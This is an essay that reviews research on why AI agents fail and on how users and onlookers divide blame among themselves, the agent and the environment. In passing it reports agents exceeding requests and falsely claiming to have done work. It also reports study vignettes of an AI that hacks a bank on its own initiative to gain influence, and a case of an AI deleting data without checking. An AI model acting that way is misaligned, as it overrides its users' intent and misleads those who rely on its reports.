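Classifying a fault is easier than locating it. Cemri, Pan and colleagues had experts read traces from seven multi-agent systems for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), and sorted the faults into 14 types. After several rounds of revising the definitions together, the annotators reached an agreement score (Cohen's kappa) of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the overlap between annotators' labels fell from 0.82 for broad categories to 0.73 for detailed ones.

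Cemri and colleagues' 14 types form three groups. About 42% of the faults concerned specification and system design, 37% were breakdowns between agents, and 21% were failures to check the work properly. The first group includes agents that ignored clear requirements or repeated steps, as well as unclear prompts, so the 42% combines faults by users, developers and models and is not the share caused by bad instructions. Failure to ask for clarification, at about 12% of all faults, is counted among the breakdowns between agents.

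These are also shares of faults, and one failed run can contain several. Hugging Face's *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* applied the same classification to 310 runs on IT-operations tasks and found an average of 2.6 types of fault per run for Gemini 3 Flash and 5.3 for the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Some faults are also harmless. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that Cemri and colleagues themselves report that faulty checking is common even in runs that succeed.

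*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) gives a more direct count of failures from outside the agent. It collected 100 failed runs on MCP-Atlas, a set of tasks involving 220 tools, and set aside 12 in which the agent's behavior had not caused the failure. With only 100 runs, the true share on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 20%. The other 88 failures may also have had causes outside the agent, since the researchers checked only whether the agent had contributed.

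Environment faults and agent faults often occur in the same run. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) gave agents unreliable tools and sorted the failed runs by what the agent did after the first tool error. In 48.6% of them, the agent kept calling tools heavily without recovering, and in 26.7% it gave up early or returned an invalid answer. A log of such a run would show both the tool error and the agent's poor response to it. Whether a better agent would have found another way depends on what other tools it had.

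Other logs contain no error message. *MAESTRO* (2026) classifies about 75% of the failures in its multi-agent tests as silent, meaning the system finished normally and produced an answer that looked plausible but was unusable. Judges who saw the final answer next to the correct one still disagreed about the type of failure. The log may also be incomplete. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* notes that the TraceElephant dataset records what each agent saw at every step, whereas Who&When records only what the agents produced. Without a record of the calendar page, a reader cannot tell whether the agent misread Friday or the site displayed the wrong day.

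### When the test is at fault

Benchmarks also help estimate how often the agent is to blame, because auditors can check whether a failed task was possible and whether the grading was fair. One of the most thorough audits is OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a problem in open-source software, and hidden tests grade the result. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one.

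They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description left out. Another 5.1% had other problems.

The same faulty tasks account for a larger share of failures as agents improve. OpenAI's percentages imply that about 82 of the 500 tasks are faulty. An agent that solves 40% of the tasks fails 300, so the faulty ones can make up at most 27% of its failures. By the time of the audit, the best score was 80.9%, which leaves about 95 failures. If that agent failed all 82 faulty tasks, they would make up 86% of its failures.

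The real share was lower, because models passed some tasks that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one case, its written reasoning drew on memorized release notes for the software, which included a requirement that the task description had omitted. A user who saw only that success would have concluded that the instructions were fine.

OpenAI at first recommended a different benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after finding similar problems there. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. Some of these faults can raise an agent's score, because the tests are so weak that they pass incomplete work. The engineers chose this as the main problem in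 9.4% of all the tasks.

Tests of customer-service agents have comparable faults. Princeton HAL's list covered 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that a later version, τ³-bench, changed 29 of the 50, including all seven in which the paper's researchers had found an ambiguous or conflicting airline policy. Two of the seven depend on the same clause. The new version permits a workaround in one and refuses it in the other, and only the simulated customer's requests make the difference clear. The policy is as ambiguous as before, so the next task that depends on it may go wrong in the same way. The fault here is in the standing rules the airline wrote, which neither the agent nor the customer could have fixed.

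The grader can also be wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a task in τ²-bench, another version of the same test, in which a customer cancels two reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. Two reservations remained, at $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. The expected answer was $1,628, which included the canceled reservations, so the grader marked the run as a failure even though the agent had carried out every expected action.

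### Why ordinary users will see different shares

A benchmark's failures partly reflect what its designers put into it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp give an example from ActBench, a set of tests in which hidden malicious content is meant to make an agent act unsafely. Replies from outside services carried that content in 84.6% of the tasks that could be classified and in 84.9% of the successful attacks, so the high share among successful attacks doesn't show that such replies are especially dangerous. After Pakhomov and Nijkamp adjusted for other differences between the tasks, the data did not show that either route was more dangerous.

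The shares in the audits depend on selection in the same way. OpenAI's 59.4% applies to tasks that a strong model often failed, so it is weak evidence about coding tasks in general. The figure of 12 runs out of 100 on MCP-Atlas depends on which tools its designers connected and how well those tools worked on the day.

Simulated customers also differ from real users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reran 165 τ-bench tasks with people in place of the language model that normally plays the customer, leaving the agent and the grading unchanged. The people behaved measurably differently from the simulated customers. A simulated customer works from a written brief that states what it wants, which few real users have.

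None of these datasets is a sample of the tasks people give their agents, so nobody knows how often the agent, the instructions or the environment is at fault in everyday use. The agent's share is probably smaller than the 88 out of 100 on MCP-Atlas. Experts don't review everyday requests, and a real booking site can require a login, change its layout or run out of tables while the agent is reading the page.

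## Do users blame the agent or themselves?

Experiments have found only inconsistent evidence of self-serving bias in users, which would lead them to blame a failure on something other than their own request. In some, users showed no general tendency to blame the software. In one recent series, people accepted more responsibility for a mistake when their partner was an AI than when it was another person.

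Only people who see an outcome as partly their own have a reason to protect themselves. Onlookers have no such reason, and in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), some who judged other people's exchanges with an AI blamed the human for poor prompting.

### Computers as scapegoats

The idea that people use software as a scapegoat is older than AI agents. Moon and Nass (1998), in *Are computers scapegoats?*, applied attribution theory to people working with computers, and later researchers cite it for the claim that users blame their own mistakes on computers. Moon (2003), in *Don't Blame the Computer*, examined how self-disclosure changes the strength of this bias. If telling a computer about oneself makes a difference, the bias depends partly on how people interact with the computer.

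Li, Cui and Hsieh (2024), in *Whose Responsibility, Humans or Automation?*, still start from the bias, assuming that people who use automation overrate their own contribution and underrate the machine's. They planned to test this in a driving simulator and expected their experiment to be one of the few in which actual users carry out a real task.

Jia, Wu and Sundar (2022) had already run a small experiment of that kind in *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*. They sent 31 students out to find three hidden treasures as fast as possible, using a navigation app presented as an intelligent teammate. Afterwards, the researchers told some students, chosen at random, that they had come first out of 74 players, and told the rest that they had come 68th. A self-serving player would take the credit for first place and blame the app for 68th.

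On average, the players did not clearly do either. The effect on how much they credited themselves was in the direction of the bias but narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), and the effect on their view of the app was weaker (p = 0.15). With so few players, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate bias.

The less sociable players did show a partial bias, attributing the result to themselves more after winning than after losing. But they also saw less intention in the app's behavior after losing, whereas players shifting blame to the app would be expected to see more. Among the more sociable players, the outcome made little difference or had the reverse effect.

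The questions also measured blame indirectly. Players rated whether they had felt in control of the game and whether the app had "deliberately acted in the given way". Someone can blame an app for a slow route without thinking it was slow on purpose. Jia and colleagues also suggest that losing a treasure hunt matters too little for people to bother denying their part in it. They contrast this with car crashes, where other experiments have found that people blame the automated vehicle more than themselves.

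### Microsoft's Office assistants

Office software once came with animated assistants that answered questions and offered tips. *An Exploratory Investigation of the Self Serving Biases of Interface Agent Users* (Serenko and Cocosila, 2004) describes a vignette study of these assistants, in which people judged written cases rather than their own experiences. Thirty people, most or all of them students, read four short cases. In two, a user searched the help menu with the assistant and either found the answer or did not. In the other two, the assistant popped up unasked with a tip that was either useful or wrong.

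Serenko and Cocosila report that participants blamed themselves when their own help search failed and blamed the assistant when it interrupted with a bad tip, but the evidence for this pattern is weak. The differences between success and failure gave t-values of 1.10 and 0.72, and with 30 people, statistical significance usually requires a value of about 2. The study found no self-serving bias, but it is too small to establish the opposite. The reported pattern is still plausible, and it would matter for AI agents because a user who starts a task may feel more responsible for it than one whose agent acts unprompted.

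It also asked participants to name the cause in their own words. For the successful help search, they credited the user's skills in 48% of answers, the assistant in 37% and the help menu in 15%. The menu corresponds roughly to the environment, since the assistant worked with it. Most experiments in this field don't let participants give such an answer.

*Are interface agents scapegoats?* (Serenko, 2007), a larger experiment with 202 Office users, again found that users did not always credit themselves with success and blame the assistant for failure. Users gave more autonomous assistants both more blame for failures and more credit for successes.

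A self-serving user would give a more autonomous assistant more of the blame for failures but not more of the credit for successes. Someone who gives it more of both may simply believe that it did more of the work. So a user who blames a booking agent for a failed reservation is not necessarily making excuses. One way to find out would be to see whom the same user credits when the agent books a good table.

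### More responsibility beside an AI

The clearest evidence that an AI partner can increase self-blame comes from *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), which reports four vignette studies with 1,801 people in total. In Study 1, 302 people imagined working in a bank's loan department with either an AI system or a colleague as their teammate. The team compared loan applications with documents such as payslips and decided how much to lend. Clients later complained that the bank had set their borrowing limits according to their backgrounds rather than their ability to repay, and an internal audit found the team responsible. Participants were not told which teammate had made the mistake.

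Participants then moved a slider between themselves and their teammate to show who was more responsible, with 100 putting all the responsibility on the participant. People with an AI teammate averaged 47.81, and people with a human teammate averaged 40.81. The 7-point gap is small (0.24 standard deviations) and stayed about the same after controlling for how capable participants thought the team was.

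On average, neither group put most of the responsibility on themselves. People with a human colleague clearly shifted it toward the colleague, as self-serving bias predicts. People with an AI teammate split it almost evenly, and their average was close enough to 50 that the difference could be chance. Their answers also varied more than the other group's. The standard deviation was 33, compared with 29 for answers spread evenly over the whole scale. Many people must therefore have answered near one end or the other, so the average describes few of them well.

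The effect was larger in the later studies, which used three sliders instead of one. The 602 people in Study 2 read about an employee whose teammate was either an AI or another employee. In one version, the team falsified clients' financial information, and the bank lent the clients more than they could afford. In the other, the team put wrong file numbers on applications, and another department had to work overtime to correct them. The employee received about 65 points with an AI teammate in both versions, compared with 51 (falsified information) and 54 (wrong file numbers) with a human teammate. Those gaps are 0.71 and 0.60 standard deviations. The seriousness of the mistake made no significant difference.

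### Why the human gets more of it

Nyilasy and colleagues think the reason is perceived autonomy, or how free each teammate seems to decide and act. People may see an AI as working within limits set by others, so they may think the human teammate could have questioned or overruled a decision. Participants in Study 2 also used sliders to rate which teammate had more autonomy, as a test of this explanation.

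Having an AI teammate raised the human's perceived share of autonomy by 17.62 points. Each point of autonomy was associated with about 0.30 points more responsibility for the human, after controlling for the type of teammate. Multiplying the two gives about 5.3 points of extra responsibility that could have come through perceived autonomy, a little under half of the AI teammate's total effect of 12.15 points.

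This calculation assumes that beliefs about the AI's autonomy affect how people assign responsibility. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have adjusted their autonomy rating to fit the answer they had just given. An experiment that varied only the AI's autonomy would be a better test.

Study 3 tested another explanation, that workers who fear AI will make them look dispensable might accept responsibility for mistakes to show that they still matter. Nyilasy and colleagues asked 296 people to imagine that their own team had approved loans beyond what clients could repay. Participants gave themselves 58.85 points of responsibility with an AI teammate and 48.49 with a human one, but those with an AI teammate did not report a significantly greater threat to their self-worth. People who felt threatened took less responsibility. A threat to self-worth therefore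 cannot explain why participants took more responsibility with an AI teammate, and may even reduce the effect.

In Study 4, Nyilasy and colleagues tested whether people excuse an AI because it seems to have less of a mind. The 601 participants rated how well their teammate could tell right from wrong, understand feelings, remember things and make plans. They rated the AI clearly lower than the human, but these ratings did not predict how they divided responsibility. People can apparently believe that an AI can plan and still think it has little freedom to decide.

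The same study compared judgments about oneself with judgments about someone else. Half of the participants imagined being in the team, and the other half read about a person called Jo. The scores show how much responsibility fell on the participant or on Jo:

| Who is being judged | Human teammate | AI teammate | Increase with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oneself | 45.30 | 55.64 | 10.34 |
| Jo | 55.08 | 64.10 | 9.02 |
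| Extra responsibility for Jo | 9.78 | 8.46 | |

People gave themselves about 10 points less than they gave Jo when the teammate was human, and about 8 points less when it was an AI. The AI teammate raised both scores by a similar amount, so people went almost as easy on themselves with an AI teammate as with a human one. The table therefore supports a more modest conclusion than that of Nyilasy and colleagues, who say the effect of an AI teammate is strong enough to override self-serving bias.

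Nyilasy and colleagues also argue that participants had no good reason to blame themselves, because nothing in the story suggested they had done anything wrong. That depends on what "responsible" means. Someone might think that the AI probably made the biased decisions but that its human teammate had a duty to check them, and people may expect more checking from someone who works beside a machine. A score above 50 may therefore reflect a view about supervision rather than a mistaken belief about who made the error.

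The sliders also offered only two targets, so participants could not blame the bank's lending rules, the data or the company that built the AI. A user whose booking fails, by contrast, can also blame the website.

### Experiments with generative AI at work

People who use generative AI at work also seem to accept much of the responsibility. *My Fault, Not AI's Fault* (Du, Lins and colleagues, 2024) compared successful and failed outcomes in an experiment with 466 participants. In both cases, participants held mainly themselves accountable but assigned some accountability to others. Accepting most of the accountability for failure doesn't fit self-serving bias, the tendency to take credit for success and blame failure on something else. Accountability is again broader than cause, since an employee who submits a report normally has to answer for it even if a colleague or an AI drafted it.

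Another workplace experiment suggests the opposite. In May 2026, Fortune reported on research led by Matthew Kropp of the consulting firm BCG, in which more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals reviewed a document containing several errors. Everyone saw the same document, but some were told it came from a human employee, others from an AI tool and others from an AI "employee" with a name. People who believed it came from the AI employee found fewer errors. They also felt less accountable and blamed the AI rather than themselves for a mistake.

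These professionals were doing a real review and overlooked real errors, so they had something to excuse. They may have blamed the AI to protect themselves. Or they may have felt less accountable from the start, read less carefully and so missed the errors. Calling the AI an "employee" rather than a "tool" may also have moved some responsibility from the human to the AI, if Nyilasy and colleagues are right about autonomy, because an employee sounds freer to make decisions.

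*What to Blame?* (Coutts and colleagues, 2024), a study of teamwork, suggests why self-serving bias might be weaker with machines. Zahra Murad, presenting the findings, said that overconfidence seems to be less of a problem when people work with a robot or an AI tool, because they learn better from feedback about their own performance. In a human team, people can keep a high opinion of themselves by lowering their opinion of a partner. This fits Study 1 in the bank series, in which people shifted responsibility to a colleague but not clearly to an AI. It is harder to reconcile with the BCG experiment, unless a name and a job title make people treat an AI more like a colleague.

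None of these experiments gave people an agent and let it fail at their own task. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying real delegation. The study used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and identified 4,367 that described an agent departing from what the user expected, for example by exceeding the request or falsely claiming to have done something. One user complained of having to watch most of the agent's actions because it strayed from the request so often.

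The posts show that some users blame agents, but not how common this is compared with self-blame. Mittal and colleagues excluded outages and tasks beyond the agent's abilities, and users who conclude that they asked for the wrong thing have less reason to post a complaint. They also surveyed 73 experienced users about how common, serious and noticeable such failures were and whether the failures would affect later delegation, but didn't ask whose fault they were. Participants thought that the most serious failures were also the hardest to notice. Users can't assign blame for a failure they haven't noticed, so the most serious failures may be the least likely to appear in complaints.

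### Why the findings can all be true

The findings seem to conflict partly because they compare different things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user takes 70% of the credit when an agent books a good table and 45% of the blame when the booking fails, but only 35% of the blame when a human assistant's booking fails. Taking more credit for the agent's success than blame for its failure is a self-serving bias. Nyilasy and colleagues found a different effect, which is that users take more blame when an agent fails than when a human assistant does. The user still blames the agent more than themselves, because 45% is less than half.

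A researcher who measured only one of these differences could correctly conclude that AI makes people evade blame or that it makes them accept it, depending on which difference was measured. Jia and colleagues compared success with failure, as did Serenko. All four bank studies were about failures, so they cannot show whether people claim more responsibility when things go well. Nyilasy and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people held AI morally responsible for their own wrongdoing but not for other people's. This difference between how people judge themselves and others can also exist alongside the effect of an AI teammate.

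People may also assign blame differently when they have lived through a failure than when they have imagined it. It is easy to accept responsibility for an imagined mistake, and Nyilasy and colleagues measured what people said, not whether they would report an error, apologize or accept a penalty. The BCG participants, who had missed real errors, were more willing to blame the AI. But the treasure hunters also had a real experience, and on average they did not clearly blame the app. Perhaps people blame the technology only when they have their own performance to defend and enough at stake to defend it. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether this is the reason.

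The kind of harm differs too. The bank's mistakes hurt other people, and an audit had already established that someone on the team would have to answer for them. Study 2 suggests that the size of the harm is not decisive, since wrong file numbers produced nearly the same result as falsified finances, but the wrong file numbers still made work for another department. If a restaurant booking fails and the user eats at home, the user may have no one else to answer to. The user then has less reason to deny fault to others and feels less duty to accept it.

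For delegated tasks, the most important difference is probably that the bank's AI was a teammate and the restaurant agent was a delegate. The bank employee assessed the same applications as the AI and shared the decision with it. The restaurant user wrote a request and then did nothing until the agent reported back, while the agent chose which sites to open, how to read their calendars and when to give up. If people assign responsibility to whoever seems free to decide, they should assign more of it to this agent than to the bank's AI. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that their effect might reverse if people saw the AI as having broad delegated authority, though they did not test this. Serenko's results fit that suggestion. So do those of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), in which onlookers in some cases blamed whichever party carried out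 a hack, human or AI.

Users who delegate a task may still have reason to blame themselves, because they chose the agent and decided how much freedom to give it. Mittal and colleagues describe research by Pochampally and colleagues in which users often felt "delegation regret" when an agent went beyond what they had meant to authorize, even if they rated the final result as a success. Regret differs from blame, but users can regret their own decision as much as the agent's conduct. Yue's "rookie mistake" looks like an example of this. If researchers had given her a slider with the agent at one end and herself at the other, she would have had to combine her views of the agent's conduct and her own decision into a single number.

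## Does a more independent agent take more of the blame?

In most experiments, onlookers blame an AI or a robot more when it chose how to act than when a person told it what to do. Results are mixed on whether they then blame the person less.

Researchers test this by writing cases that state exactly what the user specified and what the agent chose, then asking uninvolved people to judge who is to blame.

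### A request to make money

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, by María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado, tests this question most directly, in five vignette studies. All five describe the same crime, the hacking of hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank, which costs the bank and its clients millions of dollars. In four of them, the hacker is a widely used AI that a user named Henry Brown had been talking to beforehand.

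In Study 2, about 160 people each read one of three versions. In one, Brown told the AI to make money quickly by breaking into accounts at the bank, so he chose both the goal and the means. In another, he told it only to "generate money quickly", and the AI decided to hack the bank. In the last, he asked for nothing. He mentioned that he wanted funds for a political campaign, and the AI worked out that money would increase its own influence and took it. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100:

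| What the user specified | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and means | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| Goal only | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| Neither | 73.2 | 49.4 |

The AI hacked the same bank in every version, but people blamed it 26 points more if it had chosen the method. Choosing the goal as well made no further difference, though with about 55 people per version, the study could have missed a real gap of up to about 11 points. Still, blame seems to jump when the user stops specifying the method, rather than rising steadily with the AI's independence.

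The drop in the user's blame is harder to interpret, because the versions differ in more than who chose the method. When Brown specified the means, he asked for a crime and the story describes him as malicious, whereas his request was harmless when he specified only the goal. People would probably blame him less for a harmless request even if they didn't care who chose the method. A cleaner test would have the user specify an innocent method that then goes wrong.

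It is also odd that Brown got as much blame, on average, for a passing remark as for a vague request. People may think a vague request is hardly worse than a remark. But individual ratings varied widely around both averages, so many participants must have rated his blame far above or below 49.

Participants also explained their ratings. In Study 1, where the 50 participants read just a goal-only version, 26% of the explanations were about what each party intended or could foresee, 20% were about autonomy, 18% were about a broken norm and only 6% were about ability.

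### The same act by a human and by an AI

In Study 3, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles. The AI now gave the instructions, and Brown broke into the bank. Together with Study 2, this shows how much blame a human and an AI receive in the same role:

| Role | Blame if a human has it | Blame if an AI has it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifies goal and means | 86.8 | 57.3 |
| Carries out those instructions | 87.1 | 47.5 |
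| Specifies the goal only | 49.7 | 25.9 |
| Chooses the means and acts | 93.9 | 73.8 |

People blamed the human more than the AI in every role and also rated the human as more of a cause. The gap in blame was widest, at about 40 points, when the human or AI carried out full instructions. Following orders instead of choosing the means lowered an AI's blame by about 26 points, but a human's by only about 7. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as freer to depart from instructions. Nyilasy and colleagues gave a similar explanation, based on perceived autonomy, for their findings about bank employees. If this carries over to ordinary tasks, an AI agent that follows a bad instruction exactly will get less blame than a human assistant who does the same.

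Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found no such leniency toward machines. Across three studies, 628 people judged cases from driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine each acted autonomously. They blamed whoever had broken a norm more than whoever had kept to it, by about the same margin for humans and machines.

The two sets of cases are not quite comparable. Neither party in Meier and colleagues' cases was following the other's orders, so participants could not excuse the machine on that ground. In the bank cases, too, the gap between human and AI is smallest when each has chosen the means, but it is still 20 points. This may be because people react more strongly to a human bank robber than to a human who makes a bad decision at the wheel, though neither team tested this.

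Norm-breaking could also explain some of the results of Study 2. Brown broke a norm when he ordered a hack but not when he asked for money, and he got less blame when he asked for money. But norm-breaking cannot explain the AI's ratings, because the AI broke the same norm in every version and still got less blame when it was following instructions. The freedom to choose must also matter, at least for the AI.

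### Robots and warning systems

Researchers found the effect of autonomy in robots long before AI agents existed. Kim and Hinds (2006), in *Who Should I Blame?*, drew on observations of a hospital delivery robot and then ran an experiment that varied a robot's autonomy and whether it explained its behavior. People gave the more autonomous robot more credit and more blame, and gave less of both to themselves and other participants. They were not pure onlookers, since they also judged themselves. Serenko's Office users also gave more autonomous assistants more credit and more blame.

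When the robot explained its behavior, people blamed the other participants less but did not blame the robot less. Explanations reduced blame more when the robot was more autonomous, perhaps because people otherwise have little idea why such a robot acted as it did. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found, in three studies with 1,153 people, that whether an AI system was explainable made no difference to how much people blamed it, its developers or its users. The two findings may be compatible, since a system can be explainable without explaining its actions to people as the robot did.

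Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan ran one of the few experiments that let people blame the environment as well as the human and the robot. NC State's *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?* (2019) reports that 164 people read about human-robot teams that failed at a task and divided the blame among the three. When the human controlled the robot, the robot got almost as little blame as the environment. When the robot was autonomous and the human only monitored it, the robot got almost as much blame as the human. Gillan told Inverse that the results were much the same in military, medical, and factory or warehouse settings.

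The study's abstract supports only the claim that participants blamed the human and the autonomous robot almost equally, with the human blamed slightly more. The university's press release makes a stronger claim, that participants "usually blamed the robot" when it was autonomous. Someone who monitors an autonomous robot is in a similar position to a user who has delegated a task, except that the monitor is supposed to be watching. People might therefore put somewhat less blame on a user who was not expected to watch.

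People can also put some of the blame on an AI that isn't independent. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people about a driver whose car had an AI assistant that could only give warnings, by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. When the car crashed, participants rated the AI 47 points more responsible on a 200-point scale if it had been active than if it had been inactive, and the driver 28 points less responsible. A follow-up with 194 people did not describe the warning system as AI, and whether it was active had no reliable effect.

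Participants still called the AI a tool, and after a crash they held the driver far more responsible than the active AI. But when the driver avoided a crash, they held the two about equally responsible. They rated the active AI's responsibility 86 points higher after a good outcome than after a crash. If people judge booking agents the same way, an agent may get more credit for finding a good table than blame for failing to find one.

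### Does blame move, or is there more of it?

People don't always treat blame as a fixed amount to divide, so blaming the agent more doesn't necessarily mean blaming the user less. In *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame?*, Schoenherr and Thomson (2024) report two experiments in which students judged automation failures from the outside, as an auditor might. Their responsibility ratings for the operator, the developer and the AI added up to more than 100%, and depended partly on how autonomous the technology seemed.

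Schoenherr and Thomson took the excess as a sign that the students were not wholly rational. But an onlooker can reasonably hold two parties fully responsible for one failure, for example when a user leaves out something essential and the agent doesn't ask about it.

In *Hazardous machinery*, a series of three experiments, people blamed machines involved in accidents more when the story called them "autonomous robots", but did not blame the humans responsible for the robots' safe operation any less. When a military robot was involved in a civilian's death, people also blamed a more sophisticated robot more, but blamed the humans in charge about the same. In Meier and colleagues' third study, however, blaming one party more went with blaming the other less.

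Some of this disagreement may come from how researchers ask the question. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) studied perceived mind, meaning how far people think an AI can plan, decide and feel. In one study, 180 people read about cases based on real incidents, such as an AI that labeled photos of Black people as gorillas, and divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point of perceived mind on a seven-point scale, participants assigned about 4 percentage points more responsibility to the AI and 3 fewer to the company.

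Joo then varied perceived mind directly, by giving the AI a name, a height, hobbies and a dog. The 163 participants rated each party separately. They blamed the humanized AI about two thirds of a point more on a seven-point scale, but did not blame anyone else less. In a third study, 101 people again had to divide 100% of the blame, and the company's share fell again when the AI was a guitar-playing character called Tony. This evidence is weak, because the drop was significant only on a one-sided test. Still, the company was blamed less only when participants had to take blame from someone else to give it to the AI.

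A user whose booking fails probably doesn't have a fixed amount of blame to divide. They can be more annoyed with the agent without being less annoyed with themselves. A fixed total matters more when people have to divide something, such as the cost of a lost deposit.

It is also unclear how much the AI's share of the blame depends on whether people think it has a mind. The AI received a smaller share than the humans in all of Joo's studies, even when it had a name and hobbies. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people's ratings of the AI's mind did not predict how they divided responsibility. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, found correlations of only 0.12 and 0.11 between the fault people assigned to an AI and their belief that AI can plan or feel, neither distinguishable from zero. But Nguyen and colleagues asked about the AI systems participants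 use every day, whereas Joo asked about the AI in the story.

### When the developer is also a suspect

Onlookers heavily blame the company that built the agent when a story mentions it, though everyday users may not think of it. Study 4 in the Zonda series added a developer. In the goal-only version, the developer had not done enough security testing, and Brown went grocery shopping while the AI was working. Blame averaged 82.2 for the developer, 68.5 for the AI and 36.4 for Brown. In Study 2, which had no developer, it averaged 73.7 for the AI and 49.7 for Brown. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a developer reduces blame for the user but not for the AI.

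Participants blamed Brown, the user who had ordered the crime, about as much as before even when the developer knew from tests that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway. Brown got 87.5 points of blame, the developer 77.8 and the AI 49.2.

Even the goal-only result is uncertain. Brown's blame fell by 13 points, which was barely significant (p = 0.044), and the analysis did not show that it fell by more than the AI's. The story in Study 2 also had a paragraph about Brown's political campaign that Study 4 left out. Study 1 used the goal-only story without that paragraph, and Brown's blame there was 45. Measured from that figure, the drop is about 9 points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. However, the shopping trip gave people a new reason to blame Brown, so it may have hidden part of the developer's effect.

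Research on vehicles and weapons has found a similar pattern. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick (2024) compared harm caused by human drivers and soldiers with the same harm caused by autonomous cars and robot soldiers. The less the human was involved, the more people blamed the manufacturer and the technology company's executives.

Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 people to act as jurors and divide fault among the victim, the user, the company deploying the AI and the AI itself. Each juror judged two of four cases. In the case closest to a delegated task, an AI deleted business data without checking with anyone. The victim, who managed the server, had ignored two emails recommending backups. Only 37% of the judgments in this case gave the AI any fault, in contrast to the heavy blame in the Zonda studies. One reason may be that the jurors had first learned legal tests for fault, such as whether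 a party had failed to take reasonable care.

The researchers then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In the case of a leaked manuscript, three jurors had started with the same division: 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. One moved the AI's share to the company. Another spread it among the other three parties in proportion to their shares, which raised the user's to 41%. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, but cut the company's to 30%.

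In 73% of the 97 judgments in which people had given the AI some fault, the share given to the user, the victim or both later rose. Much of this was rescaling, but in 27% of the judgments the researchers could test, the increase was larger than rescaling would produce. So a user cannot count on the company to take the blame that people would otherwise put on its agent.

Dividing the AI into parts also affected how much people blamed the user. In Study 5, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. In the goal-only version, people blamed the tool somewhat more than the model (79.3 against 69.9). The average of the two, about 75, was close to what the undivided AI had received. But Brown's blame fell to 28.2, from 45 in Study 1 and 49.7 in Study 2, although his request was the same. When Brown had ordered the hack,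 dividing the AI made little difference.

Carro and Lagnado think people may divide responsibility among all the components a story names. If so, a user could look less blameworthy just because someone describes the booking agent as a planner, a browser and a calendar reader instead of as one assistant.

### What a short request does

The restaurant user's short request left the agent to choose which sites to search and to decide what "near" and "quiet" meant. Suppose the user had instead told it to search one particular site for places within five minutes' walk whose reviews contain the word "quiet". The agent might have run the same search and found nothing. Judging by the Zonda studies, an onlooker would still blame the agent more after the short request.

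But the user decided how much to write. The short request saved them effort and left the agent to make the choices an onlooker would blame it for. This extra blame shows only that the agent made the choices, not that it made them badly.

Some people may prefer to make a vague request for this reason. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) describes experiments by Köbis and colleagues in which people asked machines to behave more dishonestly when they could set a general goal than when they had to specify each action. Few people would have this motive when booking a restaurant, but someone might tell an agent to "get the refund" and prefer not to know what it wrote to the airline. If onlookers also blame people less for specifying only a goal, a vague request protects the user's reputation as well as their conscience.

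This goes beyond the evidence, because no experiment here varied only the length of an innocent request. The kind of failure may matter too. Participants rated Brown's ability to foresee that "generate money quickly" would lead to a bank hack at only 42 out of 100, whereas anyone who asks for a "quiet" restaurant without saying what that means can easily foresee a misunderstanding. People might therefore blame the restaurant user more than Brown, though a missed dinner gives them much less reason to be angry.

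Readers of the vignettes also learn what each party did. In the goal-only story, they learn that the AI decided on its own to hack the bank. But the restaurant user doesn't know whether the agent chose the five-minute limit or the booking site imposed it. People who can't see the steps have to guess how much freedom the agent had, and a short request may lead them to assume it had a lot.

Finally, the onlookers had nothing at stake, but users judging their own failed task might use the agent's independence as an excuse. Nyilasy and colleagues' participants held themselves less responsible than they held a stranger in the same position. Kim and Hinds's participants also judged themselves, and they took less of the blame when the robot was more autonomous, but also less of the credit.

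## When do users blame their own request, and are they right?

Users who suspect their own request are often right that it was flawed, but they can easily misjudge how. In studies of people revising failed requests, many changed the wording when the problem was a missing fact. Even then, the user may not be solely at fault, because an agent can sometimes look up the fact or ask for it.

### Why the request comes under suspicion

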